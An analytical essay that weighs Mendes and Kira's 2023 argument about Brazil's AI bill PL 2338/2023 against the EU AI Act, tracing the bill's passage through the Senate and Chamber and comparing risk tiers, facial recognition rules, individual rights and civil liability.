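# Beatriz Kira on Brazil's AI bill and the EU AI Act

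## Kira's argument and the bill it concerns

Beatriz Kira is a Brazilian legal scholar at the University of Sussex who also teaches at Insper, a university in São Paulo. According to her Insper staff profile, her field is the regulation of digital platforms and the oversight of technology companies' economic power. She co-leads a project comparing "duty of care" rules for platforms in Brazil and the United Kingdom, according to ProMarket.

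Beatriz Kira's contribution to the debate on artificial intelligence law is a single article of about a thousand words, *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, written with Laura Schertel Mendes and published in *Internet Policy Review* on 21 December 2023. Mendes and Kira argue that Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, shares the risk-based structure of the European Union's AI Act but is not a copy of it. They say the bill differs by also giving people affected by AI systems rights they can enforce.

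Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília who was then also at Goethe University Frankfurt, helped lead a commission of jurists in drafting the proposal behind the bill. The article therefore defends a draft that one of its own authors helped write. This is a reason to trust its account of what the drafters were trying to do, but also to treat with some caution its praise for the commission's "profound discussions" with civil society and its description of the result as tailored to Brazil.

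### The two laws

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It resembles a product-safety law in that most duties fall on the companies that develop or use AI systems, and public authorities check whether they comply. More dangerous uses carry stricter duties. The Act bans a short list of practices as "unacceptable risk", including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse for it in unrelated settings. It allows "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, if the developer manages the risks, documents the system and makes human oversight possible. Chatbots and some other systems carry lighter transparency duties, and most remaining uses carry hardly any duties. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. The EU had not published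 the Act's final wording when Mendes and Kira wrote their article, which came out less than two weeks after the EU institutions reached political agreement on 8 December 2023.

PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, a bill) would be Brazil's first general law on AI. It has two main versions. The 2023 text, which Mendes and Kira discuss, is the bill as it entered the Senate. The principles in Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023) include transparency and the prevention of systemic risk, which are also concerns of the EU AI Act, but also due process, the possibility of contesting decisions and full compensation for harm. The Senate text is the amended version that senators passed in December 2024. Like the 2023 text, it sorts AI systems by risk, and Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) describes the test as an assessment of each tool's impact on human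 life and fundamental rights. The Rio Times reports fines of up to R$50 million, a governance structure under the data protection authority, the ANPD, and a duty on companies to pay rights holders when they train commercial AI on copyrighted works. The newspaper calls copyright the most contentious issue in the debate, though Mendes and Kira's December 2023 article does not mention it.

### The December 2023 article

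The argument runs through five premises, which Mendes and Kira do not number themselves:

1. The harms of AI fall unequally, in a country that is already one of the world's most unequal. The authors have income, race, gender and region in mind, and cite facial recognition, which has led to wrongful arrests and mostly to the arrest of Black people.
2. The bill shares the EU Act's definition of AI and its risk tiers. Both texts follow the expanded definition of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, which the authors read as covering model creation and data training as well as decision-making. Both have similar lists of high-risk uses, and both prohibit uses such as social scoring, which the Brazilian bill files under "excessive risk".
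3. The bill adds individual rights, remedies and liability rules. People can claim information about any AI system they deal with, and can contest a decision with serious effects on them. They can take these claims to an authority or a court, and both the supplier and the operator of a system may have to pay for damage.
4. The bill is therefore no mere legal transplant, meaning a rule lifted from one legal system into another. Nor is it a simple case of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world through firms that apply them everywhere or states that copy them.
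5. Congress must also settle platform regulation. The EU could leave social media recommendation systems off its high-risk list because another law, the Digital Services Act, already dealt with them. Brazil had no such law, and its platform bill, PL 2630/2020, had stalled with municipal elections due in 2024.

Mendes and Kira's claim that Brazil did more than copy Europe rests almost entirely on the bill's rights and liability rules. The shared definition and tiers, which they readily acknowledge, weaken that claim. Inequality gives Brazil a motive for going beyond the European model, but that doesn't show that the drafters acted on it. The argument could fail if the rights are more limited in the bill's wording than in Mendes and Kira's summary, or if the final EU Act contains similar rights. They quote no provision of either law, and the EU Act was not yet final when they wrote, so only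 a comparison of the texts can settle the question.

Mendes and Kira also pass rather quickly over a gap between inequality and rights. A right to contest a decision is most useful to someone with the time, the schooling and perhaps the lawyer to use it, and the people Mendes and Kira worry about are the ones most likely to lack all of these. A flat ban on the worst uses, or a regulator that acts without waiting for a complaint, might protect these people better. Rights can still belong in the bill, but inequality alone cannot explain why Brazil should prefer enforceable individual claims to other kinds of protection. Mendes and Kira offer a further reason only in passing, when they say that AI law should carry constitutional values into decision-making.

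Kira seems to have a settled view, not limited to her defence of Mendes's draft, that a country can start from a foreign model and still go its own way. She has made a similar case about Brazil's digital competition bill, which, according to ProMarket's summary, builds on global models while taking its own approach.

In the rest of the article, Mendes and Kira wanted the next version of the bill to cover generative AI, classify risks in more detail and specify how people would exercise their rights. Senator Marcos Pontes had proposed a rival text that cut the chapter on rights, and they called it a setback. They thought EU approval would speed up the process in Brazil but still expected "a prolonged journey" before Congress finished. They also argued that companies should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable, and used the turmoil at OpenAI that autumn as an example.

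The article came out almost a year before the Senate voted, and Kira does not appear to have written about the bill since, so comparisons with the Senate text or the final EU Act are not Kira's.

### The bill in the Senate

The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, acted first with PL 21/2020, a bill in which deputy Eduardo Bismarck proposed principles and guidelines for AI. According to *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, the Chamber approved the bill in 2021, and civil society groups and legal scholars objected that it protected fundamental rights too weakly. The Senate took it up on 3 February 2022, as Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020) records.

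The commission of jurists was formed the same month. Its official task was to help prepare a replacement text, so from the start the jurists were writing an alternative to what the deputies had passed. The deputies now have a much-amended version of the jurists' bill before them.

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the jurists' draft as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. Accounts of later events sometimes differ on dates, and the safest source is the Senate's own log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). On 16 August 2023 the Senate joined the bill to five others on AI, including PL 21/2020, and sent them to a temporary committee. The next day the committee elected Carlos Viana as chair and Pontes as vice-chair, and Eduardo Gomes became rapporteur, the member who writes the report and, in practice, the new text.

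The committee then held ten hearings in just over two weeks. At the first, on 17 October, Mendes was one of five speakers on the jurists' final report. Pontes filed the rival text on 28 November 2023. Mendes and Kira date the filing to December, a small error that other writers may have copied.

Gomes presented a first report on 7 June 2024 and a new one on 18 June, and the committee resumed hearings in July. The witnesses on 3 July included Google's Brazilian policy manager, the banking federation, and the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat. The singers' presence suggests how far the debate had moved from the concerns of the December 2023 article. A vote planned for 9 July was postponed, and by early December senators had filed close to 200 amendments.

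The committee approved Gomes's text on 5 December 2024. Brasil de Fato attributes the result to a deal between government and opposition that allowed a "symbolic" vote, in which individual votes are not recorded. The dispute had been over passages requiring AI systems to respect the integrity of information and counter disinformation, and Gomes removed some of that language. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December. The only senators listed in the log as opposed are Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. In the same decision, the Senate shelved seven other AI bills, including PL 21/2020.

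Much of what the Senate gave up to reach such broad agreement was platform regulation. Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), a law firm briefing from that month, reports that Gomes had decided to remove everything that could be read as a mandate to regulate social media, apart from some wording on "information integrity" that the opposition still distrusted. It adds that the government had tried and failed to pass its platform bill in 2023, and that another attempt collapsed in 2024. The Senate passed its AI bill largely by keeping AI separate from platform regulation, although Mendes and Kira had asked Congress to deal with the two together.

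### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. On 4 April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered the creation of a special committee with 34 full members (Congresso em Foco, *Hugo determina criação de comissão especial para regulamentação da IA*, 2025). Motta chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had handled the tax reform, as rapporteur. Luísa Canziani became the committee's chair, and it began work on 20 May, the date announced in Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança*.

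The committee's work plan, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), scheduled hearings for June to September, followed by the drafting of a report and a committee vote. The hearings took place more or less on schedule. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation that followed them, counted twelve between 20 May and 30 September. Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) reported on 22 December that the committee had finished the year without voting, and warned that without a law, Congress and the courts might clash over AI in the 2026 elections.

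In June 2026 the bill seemed close to a vote, but Motta postponed the vote. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* gives one reason, that Ribeiro was still writing the report. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, gives another, that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Under the constitution, the bill goes to the president for signature if the Chamber passes the Senate text unchanged. If the deputies amend it, their changes go back to the Senate, which makes the final decision on them before the bill goes to the president. Deputies who intend to rewrite the bill therefore have good reason to find out beforehand what senators will accept.

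By mid-July the vote had effectively been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), which also reported that companies meanwhile faced strict demands on AI from the electoral court with no general law in place. Ribeiro, campaigning at home in Paraíba, was still rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the bill was still under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other proposals now attached to it.

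After the elections, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government named AI regulation as one of its priorities for the end of the year. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026), published on 19 November, reported that the bill was still awaiting a vote in the Chamber, and no report of a vote had appeared by early December. The deputies have had the bill for more than twenty months, a little longer than the Senate took from introduction to approval. Mendes and Kira were right that the bill's passage would be slow. Their expectation that Europe's example would speed Brazil up looks weaker. The Senate voted about a year after the political deal in Brussels, but the Chamber has not voted, even though the EU Act has been in force the whole time the deputies have had the bill.

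Platform regulation, which the Senate had carefully kept out of the AI bill, moved faster than the AI bill itself. In November 2026 the rapporteur of a separate bill on large technology companies, PL 4.675/2025, brought a text to party leaders after an understanding with the government, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Projeto para regular big techs avança com pressão de Lula na Câmara* (2026). The Chamber had passed it by 4 December, and The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) reports that it could place Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules if the Senate agrees. Headlines that week about Brazil "regulating big tech" refer to this bill, not to the AI bill, PL 2338/2023. PL 4.675/2025 covers only part of what Mendes and Kira asked for in 2023, because it deals with market power and they were mainly concerned with content moderation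 and disinformation.

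## Risk categories: what the bill shares with the EU Act

Mendes and Kira are right that the bill and the EU Act share a basic structure, but the lists of banned and high-risk uses are less similar. The Senate text and the EU Act each ban a few uses that the other allows. The Senate text's high-risk list also leaves out credit scoring and social media recommendation, which are directly relevant to Mendes and Kira's worries about inequality and disinformation.

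### How a system gets its category

Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* of 28 November 2024 put most of the Senate text in its present form, and a last round of changes followed in early December. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants first has to know whether the software counts as AI. Article 4, I of the bill covers any machine-based system that, with some degree of autonomy, infers from the data it receives how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3(1) of the EU Act is the same in substance. It also mentions that a system may adapt after deployment, but doesn't require this.

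Both definitions follow the one the OECD adopted in November 2023. The bill's 2023 text dates from May of that year, before that revision. The version Senado Federal published tied AI to machine learning or logic-based methods and left "content" out of the outputs, an awkward gap for a law that would have to deal with chatbots. Mendes and Kira also read the shared definition as covering model creation and data training, but this is hard to find in the wording. The definition doesn't mention training, although other definitions in Article 4 do, and Article 1 of Gomes's draft exempts research and development before a system reaches the market.

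The next step is the preliminary assessment, in which the firm compares its product with the law's lists to work out its own tier. The 2023 text required every supplier to do this. Under Article 12 of the Senate text, a firm "may" do it, and can expect some credit from regulators if it does. Gomes's reasons are hard to reconcile. He rejected an amendment deleting the assessment because he considered the procedure important for categorising risks, but in the same document he accepted part of another, from Senator Mara Gabrilli, that changed the assessment from a legal duty to good practice. Authorities could still demand an assessment or reclassify a system. The EU Act has no general requirement for a preliminary assessment either, though under Article 6(4) a firm that claims an exemption from the high-risk list must document its reasoning and register the system.

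The firm then checks the bans in Article 13 and the high-risk list in Article 14. Ranking job applicants is high risk under both Article 14, III, of the bill and Annex III, point 4, of the EU Act. Both texts exempt systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but Article 6(3) of the EU Act denies this exemption to any system that profiles people, a limit that Gomes's draft lacks.

If the software stays in the high-risk tier, Article 18 requires documentation, testing and measures against discrimination, with separate lists for the developer and the company that uses the system. Articles 25 to 28 also require an algorithmic impact assessment, which studies the system's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must precede the launch and continue through the system's life, and its conclusions are public except for trade secrets. The EU Act has stricter engineering requirements.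 Its Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data quality, logging and accuracy, and Article 43 requires a conformity check before sale. But the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is required only of public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The firm selling the recruitment software would have to do an impact assessment in Brazil, but in the EU neither it nor a private employer buying the software would have to do one under Article 27.

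### Pontes and the need for assessment

Senator Marcos Pontes's rival text, from late 2023, removed impact assessments along with the chapters on rights and governance. Mendes and Kira found the removal of impact assessments the most surprising cut, because they regard them as "the foundation of any risk-based approach". Their reasoning seems to be that a law cannot match its duties to each system's risk unless someone assesses that risk.

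This is too strong as a claim about how systems are sorted. The Brazilian bill uses lists to sort systems into tiers, as the EU Act does, and requires an impact assessment only for those already in the high-risk tier. If Congress deleted the assessment provisions, Articles 25 to 28, the tiers would remain. But it would lose knowledge of how particular high-risk systems affect people, and with it much of the evidence for revising the lists later. Pontes's text had a worse problem, if Mendes and Kira describe it correctly, because it lacked governance duties and a high-risk label would therefore have changed very little for the firm.

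Their argument works better against the optional preliminary assessment, which the Senate adopted a year after they wrote. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which brings together government, business, academia and civil society, argued in a 2026 technical note that the bill makes companies responsible for managing risk and then excuses them from finding out what their risks are. It wants the assessment to be mandatory, with a simple version for small firms. I think that's mostly right, but a firm that skips the assessment still owes every high-risk duty. Skipping it only means that regulators find out later, perhaps after someone has been harmed.

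In Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the record of the committee's vote, Gomes reports that he accepted parts of five Pontes amendments, along with other amendments, to cut "excessive" demands on impact assessments.

### What the lists contain

The table compares the Senate text with the EU Act as published in 2024.

| Matter | Senate text | EU Act | Brazil compared with the EU |
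|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Ban, Art. 13, I(a)–(b) | Ban, Art. 5(1)(a)–(b) | Broader on methods, narrower on intent |
| Predicting crime from personality or past conduct | Ban, Art. 13, I(c) | Ban, Art. 5(1)(d), if based solely on profiling | Broader on paper |
| Child sexual abuse material | Ban, Art. 13, I(d) | No specific ban | Broader |
| Social scoring | Ban for public bodies, Art. 13, II | Ban for everyone, Art. 5(1)(c) | Narrower |
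| Autonomous weapons | Ban, Art. 13, III | Military uses outside the Act, Art. 2(3) | Broader on paper |
| Emotion recognition at work or school | High risk, Art. 14, XI | Ban with exceptions, Art. 5(1)(f) | Narrower |
| Scraping faces for databases; inferring race or beliefs from biometrics | No specific ban | Bans, Art. 5(1)(e) and (g) | Narrower |
| Education, jobs, public benefits, emergency calls, justice, policing, borders | High risk, Art. 14 | High risk, Annex III, points 3–8 | Largely the same |
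| Credit scoring | Absent | High risk, Annex III, point 5(b) | Narrower |
| Medical AI and self-driving vehicles | High risk, Art. 14, VII–VIII | Mainly through product law, Art. 6(1) | Similar aim, different route |

Two of the broader bans are weaker than they look. Gomes's draft exempts national defence systems from the whole law, so the ban on autonomous weapons would hardly apply to the armed forces. Article 13 appears to forbid the use of profiles to predict offences, but Article 14, X treats it as merely high risk. CGI.br wants Congress to remove the overlap.

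The bill's ban on tools for child abuse material covers only systems built "com o propósito de" ("with the purpose of") making such material possible. Gomes's November draft banned any system that made it possible, whatever the maker intended, but a week later he moved the ban under the purpose clause. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing from a coalition of more than 50 civil society groups, objects that this permits a tool that generates abuse images if it was not built for that purpose. CGI.br gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced non-consensual sexual images on a large scale in early 2026 without having been designed to. Developers must still take steps against forbidden uses, but failing to do so does not make the system a banned one. The EU's manipulation bans, by contrast, cover a system's effects as well as its objective.

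Credit scoring was on the high-risk list in the 2023 text but had been removed by November 2024. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants it restored because biased scores can deny people credit and the things they would have used it to buy. The omission is awkward for an article that begins with Brazil's inequality, because the European law protects poor borrowers more explicitly here than the Brazilian bill does.

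Brazilian regulators could put it back, because Articles 15 and 16 let them add high-risk uses after public participation and a study of the rule's likely effects. Gomes insisted that the list stay open. In the EU, Article 7 lets the Commission add uses only within the eight areas Annex III already names. Gomes presented the Brazilian method as a move away from Europe's "precautionary" approach, with more of the classification left to later regulation. That makes the list easier to adapt, but it is harder for firms to predict what the law will require of them in three years.

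### Facial recognition

Article 13, IV bans real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, which mostly means live facial recognition. The exceptions cover criminal investigations with a judge's prior approval, searches for victims and missing people, grave and imminent threats to life, people caught in the act of crimes carrying more than two years in prison, and efforts to recapture fugitives or enforce warrants. The EU's exceptions, in Article 5(1)(h), are tighter. Police may look for victims and missing people, avert specific threats such as a terrorist attack, and find suspects in listed crimes that carry at least four years. They also need a national law that permits the practice and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a judge or independent authority.

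Brazil's exception for warrants sets no minimum level of seriousness, so it could cover the arrest warrants that Brazilian judges issue for unpaid child support. The 2023 text was stricter because it required a specific federal law and a judge's approval, and it had no exception for fugitives.

The Brazilian ban is wider in one respect. The EU ban applies only to law enforcement, while Article 13 has no such limit and, as worded, would also cover shops and stadiums. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to delete every exception, but its proposed wording limits the ban to public security, which would exclude shops and stadiums.

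CGI.br has a more basic objection, that the exceptions cannot work as exceptions because a camera can find a fugitive or a missing child only by scanning everyone who passes. It therefore has to be running before any judge hears of the case. The committee cites O Panóptico, a monitoring project at the research centre CESeC, whose December 2025 count found 495 active police projects potentially watching about 87 million people. It also cites Buenos Aires, where officials used a system meant for some 40,000 fugitives to obtain information on about 10 million people. The objection seems to be the strongest argument against the Senate's compromise, because better drafting of the exceptions would not answer it.

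Both organisations add that the permitted uses are not expressly classified as high risk, so the main duties might not apply. Gomes's draft requires public bodies to carry out an impact assessment before using biometric identification, which may narrow this gap. But ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), a think tank's table of duties in the two laws, lists that duty as applying only to high-risk systems, in which case the gap remains.

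Mendes and Kira's only evidence on this subject is that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were Black, and they give no source. The number matches a 2019 count by the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a research network linked to CESeC, which found 151 such arrests in a handful of states. Race was known for only 42 of the people arrested, and 38 of them (90.5%) were Black, a category that in Brazilian statistics includes people of mixed race. About half the arrests were in Bahia, where roughly four in five residents are Black by that definition. The figure therefore doesn't cover all arrests in the country, and it cannot by itself show that the software was biased or that the arrests were wrongful. It does show that the early experiments mainly affected Black people. When Gomes refused to delete the ban, he relied on the more general point that false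 matches fall mainly on groups already at a disadvantage.

The Chamber may loosen the rules further. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025) opposes a plan by the Chamber's rapporteur, Ribeiro, to do so. A separate bill on public bodies' use of facial recognition reached the Senate at the start of September 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023). The final rules may therefore end up in a different law.

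### Recommendation systems

Social media recommendation is the hardest case for the claim that the two laws share their categories. Both leave it out, but the omission has different consequences. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, while Brazil had no such law.

Gomes's November draft addressed this in Article 14, XIII, which classified large-scale automated recommendation as high risk when it aimed to maximise users' time and engagement and could seriously endanger freedom of expression, access to information or other fundamental rights. In its *Nota pública sobre votação do PL 2338* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil accused traditional industry and the big platforms of pressing senators to drop the provision. Gomes removed it within a week, saying that the wording was too generic and that the law must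 never serve to limit free expression. He also deleted risks to information integrity and the democratic process from the criteria for adding high-risk uses.

Senator Marcos Rogério then closed the remaining route with an amendment that became Article 77. Rogério (2024), in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, proposed that only specific legislation may regulate online content where free expression is at stake, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it. He based his argument on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows restrictions on expression only if a law provides for them. This is a decent reason to stop a regulator from inventing speech rules, but a much weaker one to exempt recommendation systems from impact assessment, which restricts nobody's speech and which Congress itself would have imposed by law. Coalizão Direitos na Rede says that governing these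 systems is not the same as regulating platforms, and CGI.br wants Article 77 removed because the systems it shields can themselves harm free expression.

Brazil has since filled part of the gap by other means. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court widened platforms' liability for users' posts, with a presumption of liability for paid and boosted content. If children are likely to use an online service, Law 15.211, signed that September and in force since March 2026, requires the service to manage the risks of its features. Brazil therefore has something close to the European duty for children. Neither measure makes a platform assess what its recommendation system amplifies to adults, so Mendes and Kira's objection still applies for most users.

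### General-purpose and generative AI

The 2023 text had almost nothing on models that can serve many purposes. Mendes and Kira asked the Senate to add rules, and it did. Article 29 requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems to carry out a preliminary assessment, which is optional for everyone else. If their systems pose "systemic risk", Article 30 also requires them to document tests and remaining risks, use lawfully collected data, publish a summary of the training data, reduce energy use and give other companies clear instructions.

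The EU Act also singles out systemic risk, but defines it more concretely. Article 51 presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, whereas Gomes's draft refers to possible adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights and sets no numerical threshold. The EU Act also requires more than Brazil's Article 30, which is mostly about keeping records. The EU's Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to supply a training-data summary, and Article 55 requires those with systemic-risk models to test them against attack, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

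The bill and the EU Act also differ on labelling. Article 50 of the EU Act requires providers to mark synthetic content whatever the system's risk tier. Article 19 of Brazil's bill seems just as general, but it is in the section on high-risk systems, and CGI.br reads it as limited to them. On that reading, the provider of an ordinary image generator might not have to label its output.

Mendes and Kira wanted transparency for the people and companies affected, protection against discrimination during training, and a discussion of disinformation from language models. The Senate text gives companies the information they need to use a model but has little on bias in the model's training. It is also weaker on disinformation than Gomes's November draft. Article 31 of that draft would have required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment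 and the integrity of information, but Gomes deleted it in the same round of changes that removed recommendation systems.

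## Individual rights and liability: what the bill adds

The bill's individual rights set it apart from the EU Act less than Mendes and Kira described, because the final EU Act also contains some individual rights and the Senate narrowed the Brazilian ones. The bill still goes further than EU law in letting people contest decisions that AI only helped to make. Its liability rules were once bolder than its individual rights, but they now mostly refer to existing Brazilian law.

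### Rights, duties and due process

A company that sells high-risk software owes many of its duties to a regulator. If it fails to document a recruitment tool, an authority can fine it, but a rejected applicant gains nothing from the fine and usually cannot force the authority to act. An applicant who holds a right can demand that the company respect it and go to court if the company refuses. Because every right also puts a duty on someone, ITS Rio includes the bill's rights when it counts 68 duties in the bill, against 43 in the EU Act.

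Mendes and Kira say that the rights to contestation and human intervention amount to "an informational due process". Brazil's constitution already guarantees people in court and administrative proceedings a chance to answer the case against them. Informational due process extends that guarantee to automated decisions, including those of private companies. The person must know that software was involved, learn the reasons for the decision, be able to answer them, and have the decision reviewed by someone with the power to change it.

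Each step depends on the one before, and the process can easily fail at the start. Data Privacy Brasil (2026) criticised an AI guide for Brazilian users for assuming that people will recognise an automated refusal of credit or a job. Often they won't, and someone who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to ask for an explanation.

### What the Senate narrowed and what it kept

Both versions of the bill give some rights to anyone affected by an AI system and reserve others for more serious cases. *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23*, an English translation by the law firm Campos Thomaz Advogados, contains the 2023 wording. The table compares that wording with the Senate text and EU law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

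| Right | 2023 text | Senate text | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know that AI is involved | Anyone affected, in advance and in detail (Arts. 5, I and 7) | Anyone affected, about their interactions with AI, except pure cybersecurity systems (Art. 5, I) | People who interact directly with AI (AI Act, Art. 50) or face decisions involving listed high-risk systems (Art. 26(11)) |
| Privacy and data protection | Anyone affected (Art. 5, VI) | Anyone affected (Art. 5, II) | GDPR |
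| Non-discrimination and correction of bias | Anyone affected (Arts. 5, V and 12) | Anyone affected (Art. 5, III) | Mainly equality law |
| Explanation | Anyone affected, within 15 days, renewable once (Art. 8) | High-risk systems only, within a "reasonable" time, subject to trade secrets (Arts. 6, I and 7) | Significant adverse decisions using most listed high-risk systems (AI Act, Art. 86) |
| Contestation | Decisions with legal or significant effects (Art. 9) | Decisions, recommendations and predictions of high-risk systems (Art. 6, II) | Solely automated decisions with such effects (GDPR, Art. 22) |
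| Human review | Decisions with legal or significant effects, unless impossible (Art. 10) | High-risk systems, depending on context, risk and available technology (Art. 6, III) | Solely automated decisions with such effects (GDPR, Art. 22) |

The most important change is in what triggers the stronger rights. The 2023 text let people contest a decision based on its effects on them, while the Senate text requires the system to be high-risk. People affected by a high-risk system therefore no longer have to show serious effects, but people badly hurt by any other system have no right under the bill to an explanation or a review. Senado Federal's summary of amendments from 2024 still describes these rights as covering AI with relevant legal effects as well as high-risk AI, so the Senate seems to have dropped the broader trigger fairly late.

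Borrowers lose protection because the Senate also took credit scoring off the high-risk list. Unless regulators restore it or a court treats credit as an "essential" private service, a Brazilian denied a loan by an algorithm would have to rely on older laws. The EU Act gives borrowers in that position a right to an explanation. A separate Brazilian bill may close part of the gap. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that a congressional committee approved a text that would give consumers human review of automated decisions.

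Coalizão Direitos na Rede proposes that the stronger rights apply to systems in any category once someone shows danger or actual harm. This would help some borrowers, but it is rather circular, because people often need the explanation to show that the system harmed them. The 2023 test was easier to use because a person knows she didn't get the loan even if she doesn't know why.

The Senate text also drops the 15-day deadline for explanations and lets the regulator set time limits. The 2023 text required companies to tell people in advance what a system did, who operated it and what kinds of personal data it used, but the Senate text has no such list. Its rights chapter also omits the old Article 11, which reserved the final decision for a human when the effects could be irreversible or endanger someone's life.

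Article 8 now excuses companies from human oversight when such oversight is impossible or would take "disproportionate effort", provided they adopt effective alternatives. Coalizão Direitos na Rede replies that companies should not sell a system that nobody can supervise. This argument is persuasive for high-risk systems where oversight is impossible. But the coalition's wording would also ban systems that people could supervise only with disproportionate effort, even if other safeguards worked well.

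Article 11 of the Senate text keeps the means of enforcement from Article 6 of the 2023 text: people can defend their rights before an administrative authority or in court, individually or collectively. According to Senado Federal, Carlos Viana and Marcos Pontes had proposed amendments to delete or limit this. Collective claims partly address the worry that individual rights mostly help people with time and lawyers, because an association or a public prosecutor can sue on behalf of many people who would not sue alone.

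Gomes also rejected an amendment that would have made the rights for high-risk systems depend on tests such as technical feasibility and usefulness. He declined to add the specific guarantee of human review for automated dismissals and disciplinary penalties that Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho wanted. Dismissal decisions are on the high-risk list, so the general right to review should already cover them.

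### How much of the contrast with Europe survives

Mendes and Kira's contrast with the EU Act was fair to the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, but it was already out of date when their article appeared. The European Parliament had announced on 9 December 2023 that the political deal on the Act included rights to complain and to receive explanations.

Under Article 85 of the final EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the law. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act doesn't guarantee the complainant a remedy.

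Article 86 of the EU AI Act is closer to the Brazilian approach. It lets a person ask an organisation that used a high-risk system's output to make a decision about her to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers the uses listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It does not give her a right to have the decision reconsidered.

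In the EU, the GDPR gives people rights over automated decisions. Since 2018, its Article 22 has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but that person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. Laws can authorise other such decisions if they include suitable safeguards. EU law therefore contained the core of informational due process more than five years before the December 2023 article. Mendes and Kira compare the bill only with the AI Act, which makes European protection look weaker than it is.

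Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it generally doesn't apply if an employee seriously considers a computer's recommendation before deciding. The EU Court of Justice limited this loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Senate text of Brazil's bill goes further by letting people contest a high-risk system's recommendations and predictions as well as its decisions, so a company could not avoid a challenge simply by having an employee approve the output.

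The bill's protections are a bigger advance on existing Brazilian law than on European law. Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests. It doesn't require a human to do the review, because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019. For high-risk systems only, the bill would add human review of fully automated decisions, a safeguard that Europeans already have.

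### Who pays for damage

Mendes and Kira say the rights-based approach also explains why the bill includes civil liability, the rules on who must compensate a victim. In the 2023 text, suppliers and operators of high-risk systems faced strict liability, so the victim didn't have to prove that anyone had been careless. For other systems, the bill presumed fault, and the company had to disprove it. A company could avoid liability by proving that it had not supplied or used the system, or that the victim, a third party or an outside event was entirely to blame.

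The Senate replaced these rules with references to existing law. Article 35 leaves consumer cases to the Consumer Protection Code, which already imposes strict liability for defective products and services. Article 36 leaves other cases to the Civil Code and special laws. The Civil Code normally requires fault but imposes strict liability for activities that are risky by nature. To decide which rule applies, a judge must consider the system's autonomy, its level of risk, and the kind of companies involved.

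Caitlin Mulholland, a civil law professor at PUC-Rio, calls the change a step backwards in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (2026). She argues that the jurists' version gave companies a reason to assess and document risks beforehand, because they would have to pay if something went wrong. She expects judges applying the Senate text to reach fragmented and possibly contradictory results.

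Article 37, the main addition, requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove the case or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. Mulholland welcomes this but finds it incomplete, because the bill doesn't define how much technical difficulty is enough. Victims who can afford experts may therefore benefit more. She describes the reversal as only a possibility, but the bill says "inverterá" ("shall reverse"), so the judge must reverse the burden once either condition applies.

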